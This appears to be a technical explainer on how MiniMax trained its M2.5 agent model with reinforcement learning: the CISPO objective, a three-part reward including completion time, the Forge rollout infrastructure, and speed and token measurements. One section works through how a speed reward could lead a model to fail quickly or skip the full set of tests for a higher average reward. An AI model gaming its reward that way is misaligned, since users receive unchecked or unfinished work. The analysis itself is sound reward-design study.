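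MiniMax identified this problem in early experiments for *MiniMax-M1*, where GRPO failed to encourage long reasoning. Ablations suggested that clipping was the main cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often marked points where the model's reasoning could change direction, but the base model rarely produced them. Their ratios tended to be high after the first update, so clipping removed them from the remaining rounds of updates. MiniMax later found that CISPO learned faster than GRPO on competition mathematics.

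This is a plausible reason to use CISPO for agents too, since an agent that never reconsiders a bad plan can waste many tool calls. But it doesn't explain efficient reasoning. When MiniMax trained M1 with CISPO, the model's average answer length on mathematics and programming benchmarks grew to more than 20,000 tokens as its accuracy rose. The algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, and in that case longer reasoning scored better. If reinforcement learning made M2.5 more efficient, its rewards or tasks must be part of the explanation.

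The cap reduced the weight for "Wait" from the correct value of 4 to 2, so CISPO's update is no longer an exact estimate of what would raise the average reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as accepting some bias in return for less variance.

A more serious objection to keeping every token is that it can make training unstable, as *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports. PPO drops a token once its probability has moved a long way, which limits further change, but CISPO keeps pushing it at the capped weight for as long as the training program reuses the batch. The paper also criticises GRPO and CISPO for dividing by length, which can bias the objective. MiniMax, by contrast, says it stayed with CISPO to keep large mixture-of-experts models stable. Stability may depend on details such as the cap and the number of updates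 per batch, which MiniMax hasn't published for M2.5.

### Three rewards and how the credit spreads

The advantage in the CISPO formula comes from a reward with three parts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the reward at step $t$ as

$$R_t=\alpha R_t^{\text{process}}+\beta R_t^{\text{speed}}+R_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The performance reward, $R^{\text{perf}}$, measures success at the task, for example whether the tests pass. MiniMax uses the process reward to penalise mixing languages and badly formatted tool calls, and to encourage well-structured reasoning between steps. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much process and speed count relative to success.

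The speed part is the completion-time reward:

$$R_t^{\text{speed}}=h(x),\qquad x=\frac{T_{\text{rollout}}}{T_{\text{ref}}}$$

$T_{\text{rollout}}$ is the rollout's wall-clock time, $T_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference time, and $h$ is a shaping function that converts their ratio $x$ into a score. MiniMax discloses only that $h$ falls as $x$ rises.

To calculate the advantage, MiniMax adds up the rewards from the current step to the end of the rollout, which it calls the reward-to-go, and subtracts a baseline:

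$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{p=t}^{T}R_p-B_i$$

$T$ is the last step and $B_i$ is the baseline for rollout $i$. In this formula, $t$ counts steps rather than tokens, so all the tokens in one model call presumably have the same advantage.

Suppose a 50-step rollout repairs the calendar library and earns 1 at the end, but its third tool call is badly formatted and incurs a penalty of 0.1. If we ignore speed and set the baseline to 0.25, steps 1 to 3 get 1 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.65. Steps 4 to 50 get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, because they came after the mistake and couldn't have caused it.

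This helps much more with rewards and penalties that arrive during a rollout than with those that arrive at the end. Well-formatted tool calls that search the wrong folder would still get as much credit for the final success as the repair itself, and MiniMax doesn't describe a process reward for searching in the right place.

A process reward could also encourage the model to produce more reasoning than it needs, if every well-structured piece is rewarded. MiniMax had a related problem with M1, when the models that judged its answers preferred longer ones regardless of the quality of the reasoning. MiniMax monitored output length during training and recalibrated the judges whenever length rose without better results. It doesn't mention a similar safeguard for M2.5's process reward.

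*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives a second version of the advantage's reward-to-go that multiplies each later reward by a discount $\gamma$ for every step of delay. MiniMax doesn't report the value of $\gamma$, but it would have to be very close to 1 in rollouts with a thousand steps. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away would shrink to about 0.00004 of its value.

MiniMax also says only that the baseline is computed over the rollout. It can't be the rollout's own total reward, because subtracting that would cancel out any reward given at the end. It probably uses other rollouts of the same task, as in GRPO.

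### What finishing sooner earns

Suppose two rollouts both repair the calendar library. One opens the relevant files together and finishes in 10 minutes. The other opens them one at a time, makes a few unnecessary searches and takes 20. With only a pass-or-fail reward, both have an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

To illustrate what the completion-time reward changes, suppose the reference time is 20 minutes, $\beta$ is 0.2 and the shaping function is $h(x)=1-x/2$, with a minimum of 0. All three are invented. The average reward is the baseline.

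| Time | Ratio to reference | Speed score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.15 | +0.025 |
| 20 minutes | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 1.10 | −0.025 |

The update now makes the faster rollout slightly more likely and the slower one slightly less likely. Raschka points out that such a reward can favour parallel tool calls for independent actions and discourage needlessly slow routes to a correct answer. It could also favour using fewer tokens, since tokens take time to generate. The formula has no term for good task decomposition, so dividing up a job raises the reward only if it saves time, improves the result or happens to match something in the process reward.

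Speed would matter far more if the advantage formula also divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, as the GRPO formula that MiniMax combined with CISPO for M1 does. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages would become +1 and −1, even if $\beta$ were a hundred times smaller. Whenever every rollout succeeded, even a tiny weight on speed would therefore produce a full-sized update. The formula for the M2 series doesn't include this division, although MiniMax writes in the Forge post that it uses the reward-to-go to "normalise returns".

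Without that division, individual time-saving habits produce a weak signal. Suppose opening three files together saves one minute out of 20, which raises the speed score by 0.025 and the total reward by 0.005. On a task where the model succeeds a quarter of the time, the variation in reward from passing and failing is far larger than that gain. Detecting the gain at two standard errors would take about 60,000 rollouts with the habit and another 60,000 without it.

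When every rollout on a task passes, the only remaining variation is in completion time. If completion times have a standard deviation of five minutes, about 200 rollouts of each kind would be enough. The completion-time reward should therefore improve speed most effectively on tasks the model already solves reliably.

MiniMax may have used those tasks least. When training M1 in mathematics, it removed problems that a strong model solved at least 90 percent of the time, and for the M2 series it shifted towards harder tasks as training went on. Favouring harder problems makes sense for teaching a model to solve more of them, but it could teach the model less about working quickly.

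### When a fast failure beats a slow success

A reward for speed creates an obvious danger, which is that the model might learn to give up quickly. Let $V$ be the reward for success and let failure earn 0. Suppose failed rollouts receive the completion-time reward too. A fast failure then earns $\beta h_{\text{fast}}$ and a slow success earns $V+\beta h_{\text{slow}}$. The failure scores higher when

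$$\beta\,(h_{\text{fast}}-h_{\text{slow}})>V$$

In other words, the weight on time multiplied by the difference in speed scores has to exceed the value of success.

With the invented numbers, a failure after 2 minutes has a speed score of 0.95 and earns 0.19, while a success after 40 minutes has a speed score of 0 and earns 1. The failure would earn more only if $\beta$ exceeded 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. If speed scores always lie between 0 and 1, success is worth 1 and $\beta$ is at most 1, no failure can outscore a success.

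A shaping function without a floor would be more dangerous. Suppose $h(x)=-x$, which also falls as time rises. A success after four hours would have a speed score of −12 and a total reward of 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. A failure after 2 minutes would have a speed score of −0.1 and a total reward of −0.02, much higher than the success. MiniMax's rollouts lasted from seconds to hours, so differences of this size could occur unless the function has a floor.

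The condition is easier to meet when a task allows partial success. Suppose MiniMax used the pass rate on a 20-point checklist as the reward for building an application. With the original shaping function, an attempt that met 17 criteria in 20 minutes would earn 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95, while a worse one that met 16 in 8 minutes would earn more, 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96.

MiniMax could avoid rewarding fast failures for their speed by giving the completion-time reward only to successful rollouts. The model could still learn to take more risks, because training raises the average reward over many attempts. Suppose a careful method takes 20 minutes and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a quicker method skips the full set of tests and takes 10 minutes. With the numbers from the table, the careful method earns an average reward of 0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88. The quick method earns more if it succeeds at least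 77 percent of the time. If failures also received the completion-time reward, the quick method would only need to succeed more than 75 percent of the time.

A user may want to give up some accuracy for speed, and MiniMax described its aim as an "optimal trade-off between model intelligence and response speed". But a gain in speed is hard to evaluate without the success rate.

### What MiniMax left out of the formula

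These calculations depend on details that MiniMax hasn't disclosed:

- **The shaping function.** It could be a straight line, a curve or a series of steps, and it may or may not have limits.
- **The weights.** Without $\alpha$ and $\beta$, nobody outside MiniMax can tell whether speed was a tie-breaker between correct rollouts or a serious rival to correctness.
- **The reference time.** It could differ for each task or be the same for all of them. With the shaping function above and a single reference of 20 minutes, a three-hour rollout and a four-hour one would both have a speed score of 0, so long tasks would offer no reason to hurry.
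- **Failed rollouts.** MiniMax doesn't say whether they earn anything for speed.
- **How often it pays.** The formula gives the speed reward a step number, although its value depends only on the total time. If MiniMax paid it at every step, a 10-minute rollout with 20 calls would collect 20 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 3, and a 20-minute rollout with 40 calls would collect 40 × 0.2 × 0.50 = 4. This would reward the slower rollout, so a single payment seems much more likely.

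A rollout's wall-clock time also depends on things the model doesn't control, such as how busy the servers are or how quickly a website responds. MiniMax doesn't say whether it corrects for this. Random delays would average out over enough rollouts, but they would make small improvements even harder to detect.

MiniMax's two technical accounts also define the advantage differently. The formula in the Forge post adds only the speed and performance rewards, omitting the process reward that the post describes a few lines later. The sum in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* includes all three. The Forge post also has no $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so speed and performance appear to count equally, although the scale of the speed score could already include a weight.

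MiniMax may have simplified the earlier formula, applied process penalties separately or changed its method between February and May. The release post confirms that M2.5's training used some form of process reward, but the May formula might not describe that training exactly, because the Forge post is the account closest to M2.5.

### Training on four kinds of task together

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that MiniMax applied this method to reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks together. In the Forge post, MiniMax lists reasoning, general question answering and agent tasks, and probably counts coding as an agent task.

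MiniMax mixed the domains because a model can lose old abilities while it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If MiniMax trained only on agent tasks, the model might get worse at mathematics or general knowledge. If it trained on mathematics, then coding, then agent tasks, each phase could undo some of the progress from the one before. When every stage includes all the domains, an update that helps the model fix bugs but damages its mathematics is soon followed by updates from mathematics tasks, which counteract the damage.

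The Forge post contrasts this approach with "multi-stage" reinforcement learning, while the technical report describes training in multiple stages. The two fit together if MiniMax's objection is to giving each domain a stage of its own. According to the technical report, every stage draws on all four domains, and MiniMax changes three things from one stage to the next:

- **The mix.** Early stages contain more reasoning and general tasks. Later ones contain more coding and agent tasks.
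- **The context length.** MiniMax raises the limit separately for each domain, so the model practises short tasks before long ones.
- **The difficulty.** Early stages include a broad range of tasks, and later ones concentrate on hard tasks.

MiniMax doesn't publish the proportions, the limits or the number of stages. *MiniMax-M1* describes an example of such a schedule. MiniMax began M1's reinforcement learning with reasoning tasks that rules could check, then gradually added general tasks. Later, it raised the maximum output from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in five steps, moving to the next step once the longest outputs were close to the limit and a measure of text quality had settled. For M4, MiniMax instead trained specialist models in 28 domains and merged them.

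It is also unclear whether the completion-time reward applied to all four domains. MiniMax justifies it by the delays that tools and sub-agents cause, which don't arise when a model answers a mathematics question without tools. If the reward applied only to agent and coding tasks, its influence would have grown in the later stages as those tasks became a larger share of the mix, but contexts would also have become longer and tasks harder over the same period. Even a record of M2.5 opening more files in parallel as training progressed wouldn't, by itself, show how much of the change came from the reward and how much from the schedule.

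## How Forge runs training on long agent tasks

MiniMax's algorithm needs a steady supply of finished rollouts. This is hard to maintain with agent rollouts, because they last from seconds to hours, come from hundreds of scaffolds and go out of date as the model changes. MiniMax built Forge to handle this. It controls which rollouts the model learns from, in what order, and what is in the model's context at each step, but it doesn't set the rewards.

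### Three goals that conflict

In the Forge post, MiniMax describes a conflict between throughput, stability and flexibility. Throughput is the number of tokens the system processes per second. Training is stable if successive updates don't swing the model back and forth, and flexible if MiniMax can train the model inside any agent, however it works.

MiniMax writes its aim as an optimisation problem. For any agent, the system should maximise throughput multiplied by sample efficiency, which is the average improvement from each sample. It must also keep the variance of the updates below one limit and the distance from the best achievable result below another. MiniMax doesn't give values for these limits and calls them proxies, so the formula is best read as a statement of priorities.

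Throughput conflicts with stability because rollouts vary in length. If the system waits for a three-hour rollout, machines sit idle. If it instead trains on the rollouts that have already finished, most of them will be from short tasks.

Flexibility conflicts with throughput because training data is easiest to process when the agent and the training program share their internal state, but a system built that way needs new code for every new agent. One reason is that scaffolds use text, while training uses tokens. For example, the model might output "leap-year" as two tokens. The scaffold stores the text and sends it back on the next call, when the tokenizer might split it into three. The training program would then calculate probabilities for tokens the model never produced. Engineers can avoid this by making the agent pass tokens instead of text, but few existing agents do this, and it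 gets harder when a scaffold edits the conversation.

### One request, from the scaffold to the update

Forge has an agent side, a training and inference side, and a layer between them that contains a gateway server and a data pool. The twelfth model call in a rollout on the calendar bug would pass through them like this:

1. On the agent side, the scaffold sends the current context to the gateway as an ordinary request for a model's reply, in a standard format.
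2. The gateway forwards the request to the rollout engine, which runs a recent copy of the model. The model generates some reasoning and a command to run the tests.
3. The gateway returns this reply to the scaffold, which runs the tests. One of them still fails.
4. The data pool stores the context, the reply and the test results. The scaffold doesn't wait for any training and goes on to its thirteenth call.
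5. After the rollout has finished and has a score, the training engine takes it from the data pool, calculates a CISPO update and sends the new parameters to the rollout engine.

The scaffold would work the same way with a finished model, so adding an agent to the training mostly means changing where it sends its requests. MiniMax can also add sandboxes and training chips independently.

The drawback is that rollouts go out of date, because the training engine keeps updating the model on other rollouts while a two-hour rollout is still running. MiniMax writes that the training engine stays synchronised with the rollout engine so that agents use the latest model, but doesn't say whether it replaces the parameters mid-rollout. If it does, calls 1 to 20 could come from one version of the model and calls 21 to 50 from another. The importance ratios described in the previous section can correct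 for this only if the system records the probability each token had under the version that generated it.

### White-box and black-box agents

Forge treats an agent as a white box if MiniMax has registered the agent's context management (its rules for shortening or rewriting the history) with the training system. With these rules, the system can reconstruct the model's exact input at every step. MiniMax's engineers can also change the rules and train the model with the new version.

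According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the training pipeline can also "backpropagate through" these operations. Deleting a message has no gradient, so the phrase probably means only that training can change how often the model asks for a deletion.

With a black-box agent, Forge has only the requests and replies that pass through the gateway. Suppose a customer's coding agent condenses its history before every call and gives file searches to a helper agent with a separate context. Forge records the model's input and output for each call, including the helper's, but not why the context changed between calls.

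A training sample from a black-box agent is as exact as one from a white-box agent, because each model call is a separate sample and its request already contains the whole context. However, MiniMax can't redesign a black-box agent's context management. The system also has to work out which requests belong to the same rollout so that it can give the helper's calls credit for the final repair. MiniMax doesn't explain how it does this, although a label on each request would be enough.

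MiniMax supports black-box agents because many of its customers run their own agents, and because it found that the same model could perform very differently in different scaffolds. It reports consistent gains from training on black-box agents, including ones that cut their context aggressively.

### Training with a history that disappears

Long web searches need context management. At 3,000 tokens per page, 100 pages would take 300,000 tokens, more than the 200,000 that MiniMax gives as its longest training context. MiniMax also found that a model can lose track of important details long before it reaches the limit, as old search results and reasoning pile up, a problem it calls "context rot".

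Removing old material helps with both problems, but it causes a new one if the model was never trained with material being removed. In the earlier example, about when the designer of a bridge died, the model finds the designer's name on the fourteenth page and outputs only "This page is useful, now find the date of death." That was good enough in training because the page stayed in the context, but in use the scaffold deletes the page ten calls later, and the name is lost. The model may then have to repeat the search, or it may guess.

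If the scaffold also deletes pages during training, rollouts in which the model writes the name down will succeed more often, and the updates will strengthen that habit. The model also gets used to contexts that start with a summary or have gaps. MiniMax reports that M2.5 learned this way to keep essential information and discard the rest.

Some kinds of context management leave the model less to learn. When MiniMax tested M2.5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, its scaffold discarded the entire history once the history filled 30 percent of the maximum context. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, this would happen after 60,000 tokens, or about 20 pages of 3,000 tokens each. The model then starts again from the question, and good notes don't help because they are discarded too. Training with this rule could still teach the model to search with few enough tokens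 to finish before the reset. That would contribute to the efficiency MiniMax claims for M2.5 without requiring a reward for speed.

MiniMax says that including context management in training noticeably improved performance, but doesn't say by how much. An ablation in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* offers indirect support. The model did worse on agent benchmarks when MiniMax removed its earlier reasoning from the context, especially in search and software engineering. The unfamiliar gaps may have confused a model that learned from complete histories, but the missing reasoning also contained useful information, and losing it would hurt any model. To separate the two explanations, MiniMax would have to train one model with deletions and one without, then test both with deletions.

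### Which finished rollouts the system may use

Forge also needs a rule for choosing among finished rollouts. The simplest is first in, first out (FIFO), where the training engine uses rollouts strictly in the order they joined the queue. One slow rollout at the front then holds up everything behind it. The opposite rule is to use whichever rollout finishes first.

MiniMax uses a compromise called windowed FIFO. The training engine may take any finished rollout, but only from within a window at the front of the queue. The window moves forward only when the engine has used the rollout at the front.

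Suppose ten rollouts, T0 to T9, start together, and the window covers three. T0 takes 60 minutes, T3 takes 40 and T6 takes 90. The other seven take 12 minutes or less. After 12 minutes, those seven have finished, but the engine may use only T1 and T2, because the window covers T0, T1 and T2. The other five finished rollouts have to wait.

When T0 finishes after an hour, the engine uses it, and the window moves to T3, T4 and T5, which have all finished. The engine uses those, and the window moves to T6, T7 and T8. The engine uses T7 and T8, but it can't use T9 until T6 finishes at 90 minutes.

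| Rule | Rollouts used after 30 minutes | After 60 minutes | After 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FIFO | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Windowed FIFO, window of 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Fastest first | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Fastest first keeps the training engine busiest, but it sorts the rollouts by length. If the engine updates the model after every five rollouts, the first update would use five short ones, and the second would use the other two short ones and all three long ones. With the window, if the engine takes waiting rollouts in queue order, the first update uses T0 to T4, which is the same set as under strict FIFO and includes two of the long rollouts.

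Short rollouts come mostly from easy tasks, though some are quick failures. MiniMax writes that training on the fastest rollouts first would fill early training with easy tasks and leave the hard ones clustered later. The updates would then pull the model in one direction and later in another. The model would also have gone through more updates by the time the engine used the slow rollouts, so CISPO's importance ratios would be further from 1 and its cap would apply more often.

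The scheduling rule could also affect how much the training favours speed. A system that takes the fastest rollouts first and discards any that become too old would lose slow successes more often than quick ones, so the model would learn to finish quickly even without a completion-time reward. Windowed FIFO makes this less likely because the engine can't move far ahead of a slow rollout. MiniMax doesn't say whether Forge discards old rollouts, or how long a rollout may run before the system stops it.

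The engine would use rollouts in strict FIFO order if the window were one rollout long, and fastest first if it covered the whole queue. In MiniMax's example, the window is 30 percent of the queue, so with 1,000 rollouts the engine could use up to 299 others before it had to wait for the one at the front. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that this setting greatly reduces idle time while staying close to the original order, but doesn't give measurements.

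It is also unclear what each place in the queue holds, since MiniMax calls it a "task" and a "trajectory" almost interchangeably. The baseline for the advantage probably comes from several rollouts of the same task. If so, the engine needs all of them before it can calculate the advantage, and each place may hold a whole group, which is ready only when its slowest rollout has finished.

### Processing shared text once

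Treating every model call as a separate sample takes a lot of computation. The context for call 50 contains most of the context for call 49, so processing the samples independently repeats nearly all of the work.

Suppose a rollout has four turns of 1,000 tokens each, and the scaffold simply adds each turn to the history. The four samples have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000. The rollout itself contains only 4,000 different tokens, so separate processing handles 2.5 times as many as necessary. For $n$ turns of equal length $L$, the ratio is

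$$\frac{L(1+2+\cdots+n)}{nL}=\frac{n+1}{2}$$

Forge avoids the repetition with prefix tree merging. A prefix is the opening text that several samples share. The training engine arranges the samples as a tree, with the shared text as the trunk and the differing continuations as branches, and processes each part once. It then uses stored information about the tree to calculate each sample's contribution to the update separately.

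Merging gives the same result as separate processing because the model's calculations for a token depend only on the tokens before it. The opening of a conversation therefore produces the same internal values whatever comes next. The engine only has to prevent tokens on one branch from using information from another, which it does with specialised attention software. Merging reduces the computation needed for training without changing what the model learns from a given set of rollouts.

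MiniMax reported in its release post that the method made training approximately 40 times faster. The Forge post also says 40 times, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says "up to" 40 times, which makes the figure a maximum rather than a typical result. By the formula above, a 40-fold saving needs $n+1=80$, or 79 turns. Rollouts of that length are plausible for M2.5's training, but the formula omits several important factors.

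For 79 turns of equal length, merging reduces the number of tokens processed by a factor of 40. The computation for attention depends on how many pairs of tokens the model has to compare, and merging reduces that number by a factor of about 27. The overall saving would fall between the two, depending on how much of the computation goes to attention.

The formula also assumes turns of equal length, and a long opening makes the saving larger. If the instructions, tool list and bug report take up 20,000 tokens and each of 50 turns adds 400, processing the turns separately requires about 1.51 million tokens, about 38 times the 40,000 required when they are merged.

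Context management reduces the saving because it breaks up the shared text. If a scaffold replaces the history with a short summary halfway through an 80-turn rollout, the rollout becomes two 40-turn runs that share little text, and the saving drops from about 40-fold to about 20-fold.

MiniMax's 40-fold figure compares merging with processing every call separately, which is the most wasteful option for a simple conversation. When a scaffold only adds to the history, a training program can avoid that repeated work without a tree by processing the whole rollout as one long text and updating the model on its own outputs within it. The tree is more useful when a scaffold rewrites part of the history or when several rollouts share an opening, since one continuous text can't represent those cases correctly.

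The figure applies to training, not to generating rollouts. Suppose updates and generation each took half the computing before MiniMax introduced merging. Cutting the computing for updates by a factor of 40 would reduce the total to 0.5 ÷ 40 + 0.5 = 51 percent of what it was, so the whole process would be about twice as efficient.

MiniMax therefore also sped up generation in three ways. The rollout engine uses the model's extra prediction modules to draft several tokens at a time, and MiniMax keeps training these modules so their drafts keep matching the model as it changes. Separate groups of machines process the input and generate the output, so long inputs don't delay replies already in progress. A shared store keeps the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and Forge chooses a machine for each request by weighing the wait there against the overhead of moving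 those results.

These improvements also shorten every rollout's wall-clock time, which the completion-time reward measures. The reward would therefore rise as the servers got faster, unless MiniMax adjusted the reference time or compared only rollouts generated under similar conditions.

### Does the model work well in unfamiliar scaffolds?

MiniMax says that training across many scaffolds taught M2.5 to work in new ones. As evidence, it tested M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, using two coding agents that it called "out-of-distribution", meaning different from those in training. With Droid, M2.5 fixed 79.7 percent of the bugs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 78.9 percent. With OpenCode, M2.5 fixed 76.1 percent and Opus 4.6 fixed 75.9 percent.

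The Forge post makes the OpenCode result harder to interpret, because MiniMax mentions training "our OpenCode Agent entirely as a black box". If that was the same program and the training went into M2.5, the 76.1 percent shows only that M2.5 works well in a scaffold it had practised with, not in an unfamiliar one.

Both statements could be true. "Our OpenCode Agent" may be a modified version with different tools or prompts. MiniMax also describes the black-box training as a dedicated experiment, which may have used a separate copy of the model. But in the same passage, it credits this approach with M2.5's compatibility with many agents. Until MiniMax clarifies this, the OpenCode score shouldn't count as evidence of generalisation.

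The Droid score is better evidence. M2.5 scored 80.2 percent in Claude Code, the scaffold MiniMax used for its main result, with MiniMax's own system prompt replacing the default. In Droid, with the default prompt, the model scored only half a percentage point lower. But MiniMax doesn't list the hundreds of scaffold types it used in training, so outsiders can't check how much Droid differs from them.

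M2.5 scored 3.6 points lower in OpenCode than in Droid, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.0 points lower, so most of the drop seems to come from OpenCode itself and not from a weakness of M2.5. M2.5's lead over Opus amounts to four bugs in Droid and one in OpenCode, which is too small to show that either model is better.

These scores also test generalisation only across scaffolds, because the bugs are the same each time. If M2.5 had an advantage on this benchmark for another reason, such as training on similar repositories, that advantage would carry over to every scaffold.

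MiniMax similarly says that M2.5 is more stable on search tasks in unfamiliar scaffolds. The Forge post lists "Truncate BC" among the context-cutting strategies that M2.5 can work with. If BC stands for BrowseComp, MiniMax may have trained the model with a strategy much like the one used in its BrowseComp test.

Even if M2.5 generalises across scaffolds, reinforcement learning in Forge may not be the only reason. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax deliberately varied the scaffolds when it collected example trajectories from teacher models for search, office and spreadsheet tasks, so the model could have learned some of its flexibility by imitating them. A direct test would exclude several named scaffolds from all training, then use them to compare a model trained with many other scaffolds against one trained on the same tasks with a single scaffold.

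### What MiniMax changed for M4

In February, MiniMax wrote that Forge had resolved the "impossible triangle" of throughput, stability and flexibility. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026), a post published on 4 December, describes the first version more modestly. It says that version got reinforcement learning working end to end on both black-box and white-box agents, which settled "whether we could train them at all", but made only an initial round of speed improvements. These presumably included windowed FIFO and prefix merging.

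The second version had to run the same kind of training at a much larger scale. MiniMax gives the targets as 3 trillion parameters, a cluster of 10,000 accelerator chips and a context of a million tokens, five times the 200,000 that Forge handled for M2.5. MiniMax again describes its goals as stability, throughput and flexibility, so the conflict between them remained.

At that size, hardware failures become routine. If each of 10,000 accelerators failed once every five years on average, one would fail about every 4.4 hours. If the system stopped and restarted each time, its longest rollouts would be hard to finish. In its announcement of M4, MiniMax says it built fault tolerance into the training and inference engines, the clusters and the sandboxes, so that a single failure no longer interrupts training. MiniMax also had to support several kinds of chip at once, and it optimised the scheduling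 together with the engines.

The cost of generating rollouts also influenced the model's design. M4's attention mechanism uses a quarter of the previous version's memory per token to store intermediate results and generates text with eight times the throughput. MiniMax says this efficiency made large-scale reinforcement learning affordable.

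## MiniMax's before-and-after measurements of speed and tokens

MiniMax's main evidence that M2.5 works efficiently is a comparison with M2.1, the previous release, on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax reports these averages for a single bug:

| Average per bug | M2.1 | M2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish | 31.3 minutes | 22.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes, or 27 percent, less |
| Tokens | 3.72 million | 3.52 million | 0.20 million, or 5.4 percent, less |

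MiniMax calls the change in time a 37 percent speed improvement, which is also correct, because an agent that needs 22.8 minutes per bug instead of 31.3 gets through 31.3 ÷ 22.8 = 1.37 times as many bugs in the same time. But the wait for a single repair is only 27 percent shorter.

Time fell by a much larger percentage than token use did. If time had fallen in proportion to tokens, M2.5 would have saved 5.4 percent of 31.3 minutes, or 1.7 minutes. That is about a fifth of the actual saving, so something else must explain the other 6.8 minutes.

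### How far to trust the averages

MiniMax published only the averages, not how much individual rollouts varied. It averaged its benchmark scores over four runs, but doesn't say whether it did the same for time and tokens.

If MiniMax ran each model once on 500 bugs, and completion times had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 minutes. A saving of 8.5 minutes would then be far too large to be chance. The drop in tokens is less certain. With a standard deviation of 3 million tokens, the standard error would be 0.19 million, about as large as the drop. Comparing the models bug by bug would be more precise, but that needs data MiniMax hasn't released.

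A few very long rollouts can also skew an average. If 5 percent of M2.1's rollouts had got stuck for three hours each, the rest would have averaged 23.5 minutes, close to M2.5's 22.8. M2.5's lower average might then reflect fewer stuck rollouts rather than faster fixes for a typical bug. Median times would help distinguish these explanations.

M2.5 fixed 80.2 percent of the bugs, and MiniMax reports that its programming scores improved substantially over earlier versions. It therefore doesn't seem to have saved time by stopping before the work was done.

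### Most of the tokens are input that the model reads again

Almost all of the 3.52 million tokens per bug are almost certainly input, rather than reasoning or other text that M2.5 generates. At 100 tokens a second, the faster of the two speeds at which MiniMax sells M2.5, a model that generated text without a break for 22.8 minutes would produce 100 × 60 × 22.8 = 136,800 tokens, which is under 4 percent of the total.

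This is an inference, because MiniMax doesn't report input and output tokens separately. The inference assumes that the model ran at no more than 100 tokens a second and generated one reply at a time. Sub-agents working in parallel could produce more, but about 13 of them would have to generate text for the whole 22.8 minutes to make output even half of the total. Output is probably well below 136,800 tokens, since the model generates nothing while it waits for tests to run.

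A measurement of a later MiniMax model, M4, fits this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, ran M4 through its set of benchmarks and counted 143 million output tokens and 13.9 billion input tokens, so output was about 1 percent of input. This is only a rough guide to M2.5, because M4 is a different model and the tasks weren't all bug fixes.

The input is so large because the scaffold sends the history again with every model call. Suppose M2.1 fixes the calendar bug in 65 calls. The instructions, tool list and bug report take up 15,000 tokens, and each call adds 600 tokens of output and 700 tokens of tool results to the history. The total is

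$$65\times 15{,}000+\frac{65\times 64}{2}\times 1{,}300+65\times 600=3{,}718{,}000$$

The first two terms are input and the last is output. The history never exceeds about 100,000 tokens, but the model reads most of it dozens of times. It also rereads its own reasoning, which the scaffold keeps in the history and sends back, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*.

These invented numbers match M2.1's reported average of 3.72 million. Very different changes could bring the total down to M2.5's 3.52 million:

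| What changes | Model calls | Output per call | Total output | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (M2.1) | 65 | 600 | 39,000 | 3.72 million |
| Shorter output | 65 | 510 | 33,150 | 3.52 million |
| Two fewer calls | 63 | 600 | 37,800 | 3.52 million |
| Seven fewer calls, longer output | 58 | 870 | 50,460 | 3.52 million |

Total output falls by 15 percent in one case and rises by 29 percent in another, so the published token figure can't show whether M2.5 reasons more briefly than M2.1. MiniMax would have to publish the output tokens separately to show that.

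### Fewer rounds of searching

MiniMax also compared M2.5 with M2.1 on web search. It reports that M2.5 got better results with approximately 20 percent fewer rounds on several benchmarks, including BrowseComp, Wide Search and RISE. Wide Search requires collecting many facts from across the web. RISE is an internal benchmark of questions from human experts that the agent answers using a web browser.

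A round is presumably one model call plus the results of its tool calls. The number of rounds is a better measure of how an agent works than time, because a faster server doesn't change it. But MiniMax gives a single rounded figure for all the benchmarks together and doesn't report the rounds, tokens or time for each one.

A model can finish in fewer rounds by choosing better searches or by running some of them in parallel. Suppose M2.1 answers a question in 40 rounds with one search each. M2.5 could need only 32 searches because it chooses better ones, which would show better judgement. It could also run the same 40 searches in 32 rounds by issuing two at once in eight of those rounds, which would only show parallel tool calling.

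The history resets in MiniMax's BrowseComp test may also have increased the number of rounds saved. An agent that finds the answer just before a reset avoids repeating its earlier searches, so a modest improvement in searching could save many rounds.

M2.5 probably didn't cut its model calls by 20 percent on software bugs. In the calendar example, going from 65 calls to 52 would reduce total tokens by 32 percent, about six times the drop MiniMax measured. M2.5 could have made that many fewer calls only if each call added much more text to the history.

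### Where the 8.5 minutes could have come from

MiniMax attributes M2.5's time savings to task decomposition, token efficiency and serving speed. For the drop from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes, it also mentions "improvements in capabilities such as parallel tool calling". It doesn't say how many minutes each factor saved.

For an agent that makes one model call at a time, the time is roughly

$$T=\frac{O}{s}+C\ell+W$$

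Here $O$ is the number of output tokens, $s$ is the output speed, $C$ is the number of model calls, $\ell$ is the average wait before each reply starts, and $W$ is the time spent waiting for tools.

- **Token efficiency** lowers $O$ if the model reasons more briefly. Shorter input also reduces $\ell$ a little.
- **Serving speed** raises $s$ and can lower $\ell$.
- **Parallel tool calling** lowers $C$, because one call replaces several, and $W$, because the tools run at the same time. Three commands of 20 seconds each take a minute in sequence but only 20 seconds together.
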